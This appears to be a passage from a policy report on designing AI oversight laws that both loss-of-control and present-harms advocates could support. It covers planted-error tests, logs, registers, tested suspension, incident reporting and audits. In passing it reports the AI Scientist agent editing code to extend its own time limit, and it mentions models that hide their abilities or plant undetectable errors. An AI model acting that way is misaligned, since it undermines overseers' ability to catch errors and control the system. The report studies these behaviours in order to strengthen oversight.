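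A broad bill might also pass without the shutdown power that matters most to safety advocates. Such a power is hard to write and easy to attack, so legislators could remove it, keep the milder duties, and still say they had passed a law on AI safety. For someone who thinks AI might escape human control, such a law could be worse than none if it persuades people that the problem has been solved.

Some safety advocates also fear that their organisations may gradually stop talking about an AI takeover if they depend on partners who find the subject embarrassing. The Elders' declaration is consistent with this fear, although its signatories may simply have chosen subjects they agreed on.

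The two groups sometimes want incompatible things. Some loss-of-control advocates would prefer that only a few companies build the most advanced AI, because a government can watch a few companies more easily and they may race each other less. Many present-harms advocates see a few very powerful AI companies as the problem. Both sides could sign a statement supporting "responsible development", but no bill could satisfy both on this point.

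These objections are reasonable, but narrow bills have not protected the worst-case clauses either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and legislators removed the audits from SB 53, even though neither bill had rules on hiring or benefits that could have drawn extra opponents. The number of opponents matters less than whether they include the governor or the largest companies.

### Separate but friendly campaigns

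The two groups could also run separate campaigns and help each other. In the invented example, if each clause becomes its own bill and each bill passes with probability *r*, each group can expect *r*(10 + *v*) points. Separate bills are then better for both groups than the joint one whenever *r* is greater than *p*, whatever *v* is. A higher *r* is plausible if each bill faces only its own opponents. With *r* at 0.35 and *v* at 2, each group expects 4.2 points instead of 3.6.

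But the bills are unlikely to be equally popular. If the shutdown bill has a 50 percent chance of passing and the review bill only 20 percent, loss-of-control advocates expect 5.4 points. Present-harms advocates expect 3, less than the 3.6 they would get from the joint bill. Separate campaigns therefore favor the group whose bill is easier to pass. In Congress that is probably the loss-of-control side, while in California it was the unions.

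The group with the easier bill would have to offer something to make the arrangement fair. It could testify for the other bill, or at least tell its partner before accepting a deal. It could also promise to refuse any bill that cancels the other group's existing laws. That promise would be the most valuable because it rules out the worst case in the example, in which one group's success harms the other. It might also be the hardest to keep, since the industry often wants such pre-emption in exchange for a frontier law.

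Running separate campaigns would barely change how the two groups already work. Helping each other would be newer, at least for loss-of-control groups. To register its support for California's next automated-decision bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would only have to write a letter, though it might lose some goodwill among employers. Civil rights groups would then have a better reason to speak up the next time a legislature tries to remove the audits from a frontier AI bill.

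## What would an oversight law that serves both groups contain?

Neither group has published a bill that covers the full range of human oversight, from a caseworker's review of individual cases to the power to shut a system down. But existing laws and separate proposals contain most of what such a bill would need. The table combines eight clauses that no named group has proposed together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share remedies as well as concerns. Ethics researchers develop audits to detect bias, for example, while safety researchers develop risk assessments and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers in both fields also distrust current tests of AI and study how people work with it. These overlaps lead fairly directly to clauses on tests, records and audits. The clauses on registers and suspension come more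 from the idea of gradual disempowerment.

| Clause | What present-harms advocates gain | What loss-of-control advocates gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof that overseers catch errors** | Fewer wrongful decisions | Evidence that people would notice misbehaviour | Researchers have proposed it |
| **Time, training and authority** | A reviewer who can reverse a refusal | An overseer who can stop the system | Partly EU law, applying from December 2027 |
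| **Full rework of random cases** | A measure of discrimination | Staff who stay in practice | Synthesis, based on rules for pilots and reactor operators |
| **Open logs** | Evidence for an appeal | A record of what an AI agent did | Partly law in the EU and California |
| **Public register of handovers** | Notice of where software decides | A view of growing dependence | Registers of systems exist; the rest is synthesis |
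| **Tested suspension** | Benefits still paid when a faulty system stops | A stop button people can afford to press | Synthesis |
| **Reports of both kinds of incident** | News of rights violations | News of AI evading restrictions | Separate duties exist; a joint one is synthesis |
| **Independent audit** | Bias tests | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Both groups have proposed it, separately |

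### Proof, time and practice

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an organisation can check this. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers can watch whether overseers notice and correct bad outputs. The checklist is much cheaper, but a company could tick every item while its overseers missed most errors.

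A joint law could require the second kind of test. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting known errors among verified cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. One of them works at Redwood Research, which supported both of California's frontier bills. They would also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Their measure comes from psychology:

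*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad outputs the reviewer rejects, the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs she rejects, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one reviewer rejects 50 percent of bad outputs and 5 percent of good ones. Her score is 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.6. A colleague who rejects 70 percent of bad outputs and 25 percent of good ones scores only 1.2. He catches more bad outputs but is worse at telling good from bad. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading some of the cases as well.

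The hypothetical benefits agency should plant errors in cases from both groups of claimants. It would then learn whether its reviewers miss more of the errors in group B's cases, which their ordinary corrections cannot show. A regulator should choose the errors, because the test could fail if the agency planted only easy ones. The test would also reveal little about an AI that deliberately made errors of a kind nobody had thought to plant.

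Article 26 of the EU's AI Act already requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for oversight. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) want organisations to provide time and staff for oversight and to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or contest its output. They argue that "a pause button does not help" a user who cannot tell what the agent has done.

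A fixed number of minutes per file would be easy to enforce, but reviewers could get around it by leaving a file open while doing something else. It would be better to measure how long reviewers need to pass the planted-error test and give them at least that long on real cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would slow them down, but a trial cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) gives some reason to think it worthwhile. In the trial, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

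Workers' authority to override AI also needs protection from managers. California's SB 1011, a 2026 bill on AI in electricity and other utilities, would have given workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also banned performance targets that might push them to accept the model's recommendations, according to Khan (2026) in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* Utilities would have had to file a safety plan covering bias testing and human override before using a high-risk system, BillTrack50 reports. This is a rare example of a bill that addresses both groups' concerns. Its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, had it moved to the inactive file in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

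Having staff fully redo a random sample of cases would keep them in practice and measure the AI's errors. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. American regulators already require practice in some other jobs. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

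It is unclear how much rework would be enough. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated a policy of one AI-free day in each five-day week. Human capability ended at 0.305 on the model's scale, compared with 0.159 without the policy, but still well below the model's resilience threshold of 0.5. These numbers don't carry over to a real office, but they suggest that a token sample could measure discrimination adequately and still preserve little skill. Managers would also need to choose the cases at random and hide the AI's answer, or the rework would become another cursory check.

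### Records people can use

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still be useless for oversight. If the log shows that an official clicked "confirm" at 10:42 but not what was on her screen, nobody can tell whether she had a chance to notice a mistake.

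A joint clause could give regulators the full log and give each affected person the part about their own case. California has adopted a version of this for workers. Under the signed text of SB 947, an employee whose employer relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss them can request a meaningful description of their own data that the software used. The employer must anonymise information about anyone else. Regulators will often need records from the AI's developer as well. Passi and Singh argue that access to the relevant logs should be a condition of adopting the system, so that it doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill after something has gone wrong.

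The EU already has a public database of AI systems, and California requires a state department to keep an inventory of high-risk systems that state agencies use or plan to use. A register of handovers would also record how many people used to make a decision, how many still can, and which underlying model the office now depends on. The idea of adding these details is this report's own synthesis.

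An oversight law could also require legislators to approve some handovers of decisions to automated systems in advance. An Austrian draft law would let authorities make fully automated decisions with legal effect, and would mostly leave later regulations to specify which ones. *No Human Required*, by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, argues that the Austrian constitution requires parliament to decide this by law. That requirement would also suit the Future of Life Institute, whose declaration asks for democratic support for decisions about AI's role in civic life.

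An agency could avoid the register by describing every system as "decision support". The law could prevent this by treating the software as the decision-maker once staff accept nearly all of its recommendations, say 98 percent. This rule would cover some excellent systems as well as offices that review carelessly. That is an advantage for people worried about gradual disempowerment, because staff are most likely to lose their skills when the software is excellent.

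### A system that people can afford to stop

Article 14 requires a stop button, and Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. But an agency that cannot pay benefits without its software will be very reluctant to press the button. A suspension clause would require providers of essential services to switch the system off periodically and continue the work without it.

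Gan and Gan's model shows why good everyday performance is poor evidence that an organisation could do this. In their hypothetical example, staff check work with the help of an automated checker. They catch 99.3 percent of errors with the best checker and 86.8 percent with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker stops paying for practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent in the organisation with the weakest checker.

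Training staff after the failure would come too late. If people lose a fraction of their capacity each month, the required starting reserve is

starting reserve = minimum needed ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

where *q* is the share of capacity that survives each month and *L* is the number of months before new training helps. Suppose the benefits agency needs the work of ten experienced caseworkers to keep urgent payments going, loses a tenth of its capacity a month, and takes four months to train replacements. It must start with 10 ÷ 0.9³, or the equivalent of about 14.

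An organisation that can safely postpone its decisions may need no reserve. An employer, for example, can usually delay hiring for a month. Benefits claimants must still pay rent while they wait for a decision, so the clause should apply mainly to benefits, health care and similar services. It would still stop a system in only one organisation at a time, so loss-of-control advocates would need a separate power over developers, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

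### Incidents and audits

Incident reporting is probably the easiest clause for both groups to support. Passi and Singh want organisations to define incidents in advance, and to include not only security breaches but also unauthorised tool use and results obtained by an improper method. They cite the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nobody was hurt, so something like this would not be a critical incident under California's SB 53.

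A combined version would require companies to report when a system violates someone's rights or gets around a restriction, even if no one is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach. Discrimination usually shows up only as a pattern, so companies should also have to report when an audit or a rework finds that one group of people suffers clearly more errors. SB 1011 offers a model for deadlines. According to LegiPlex, it would have required utilities to report serious events within 24 hours and their root causes within 30 days. Deadlines don't help if the company never notices the incident, which is one reason to combine reporting with audits.

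The Leadership Conference and the Future of Life Institute have already asked Congress for compulsory audits, in separate letters. California's new audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are weaker. They set up a voluntary system, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Several AI safety organisations supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. AB 1405 adds a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

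The companies that most need an audit are the least likely to volunteer for one. Even a compulsory audit could fail if one firm tried to test for everything, since a specialist in hiring discrimination may know little about models that hide their abilities. The law could instead require separate audits for each kind of problem, with all results going to the same regulator.

### What a joint law would probably leave out

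Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to classify the disagreements between the fields, so that people know which can be bridged and which require political negotiation. At least three demands probably require negotiation.

**Bans on police and border uses.** EDRi has long campaigned to ban biometric mass surveillance, and many rights groups want other limits on police and migration authorities. The Future of Life Institute's declaration opposes AI that curtails liberty but does not mention police or borders. Its supporters include civil-liberties advocates and Steve Bannon, who would probably reject a ban on tracking immigrants.

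The Future of Life Institute wants **a prohibition on superintelligence** until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and strong public support. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for this, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry among others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). AlgorithmWatch and DAIR criticise the fears behind such a ban. But the two groups are not completely divided, since the declaration contains the same prohibition and Hardin lists Meredith Whittaker and several unions among the declaration's supporters.

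The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, which relied on a threshold based on computing power. AlgorithmWatch objected to singling out the most capable models in the AI Act, because an average model can also do a lot of harm. This disagreement looks the easiest to settle, because the AI Act already uses a computing threshold for some developers' duties and regulates high-risk systems by their use.

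A private right to sue might also be dropped, but in this case mainly because businesses resist it. The Leadership Conference demands such a right, and the Future of Life Institute's declaration supports legal liability for developers and deployers, though it does not specify who may sue. Governments have also been reluctant. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has offered no successor, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

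SB 947 is an example of what advocates might get instead. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and the statute does not expressly let workers sue. But the signed text fixes a weakness in the June version. In an enforcement case, once it is proven that the employer used software in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. This helps a dismissed worker considerably if an official takes up the case.

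### Cost, delay and paperwork

Official cost estimates are old and assume fairly light oversight. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected human oversight to cost the user of a high-risk system roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At an assumed €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours. The invented benefits agency used 3,333 hours, which would cost about €133,000, or €1.33 per claim. The cost per claim seems affordable for a decision about someone's income, but the total is far above the Commission's figure and doesn't include audits or suspension exercises.

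Gan and Gan's model suggests that the cost would fall unevenly. Requiring organisations to catch at least half of all errors when their AI checker fails would add nothing to costs in those with weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill to do so. It would add about 15 percent in the one with the best checker. The organisations with the best AI would therefore have the strongest reason to oppose the rule. The model also supports having a rule. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors keeps so little skill that it catches 23 percent of them when its checker fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all the harm.

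Small firms would struggle to run outage exercises and tests with planted errors. Langer and colleagues note that proper tests need expertise in psychology or user research, which few small companies have. A legislature could limit these duties to public agencies and large companies.

The law could also reduce delay by introducing its clauses in stages. Logs, registration and incident reports could start at once. Minimum catch rates need trials first, and the law should set a date for them. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.

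The complaint about paperwork is partly right. Besides objecting to SB 7's notices, Governor Newsom said the bill failed to address misuse directly, according to HR Dive. Critics of token oversight have a similar worry. Khan describes bills under which a company doesn't have to disclose its use of AI if a human has reviewed the document, so a quick glance can remove the patient's right to know. A joint law should never let human review remove another protection. It should also attach a consequence to each test. For instance, if reviewers fell below the minimum catch rate, the agency would have to stop issuing refusals based on the AI's advice until the reviewers passed.

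### Dependence across the whole society

Even a well-enforced oversight law deals with one use of AI at a time, while gradual disempowerment results from the combined effect of many handovers to AI. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that rules about the accuracy or bias of a decision do not address the skills people lose after years of relying on the machine.

The register and the suspension exercises answer this only in part. Suppose fifty benefits agencies each plan to borrow caseworkers from their neighbours during an outage. Every exercise succeeds because only one agency switches off its system at a time. But all fifty use the same underlying model, so if it fails, no agency has caseworkers to lend. A regulator could find this weakness if the register listed the model each agency uses and the law allowed joint exercises. Both ideas are part of the synthesis.

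*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the existential danger in people permanently losing the ability to revise such arrangements, not in delegation itself. By that standard, an oversight law can help by keeping particular handovers reversible. It cannot stop customers from preferring companies that employ almost nobody, or a government from needing fewer taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues' other remedies, listed in *Interventions for Maintaining Human Oversight*, include limits on AI owning assets and progressive taxes on revenue from AI to pay for human participation in important sectors. Those would need separate laws, and probably a different coalition to pass them.
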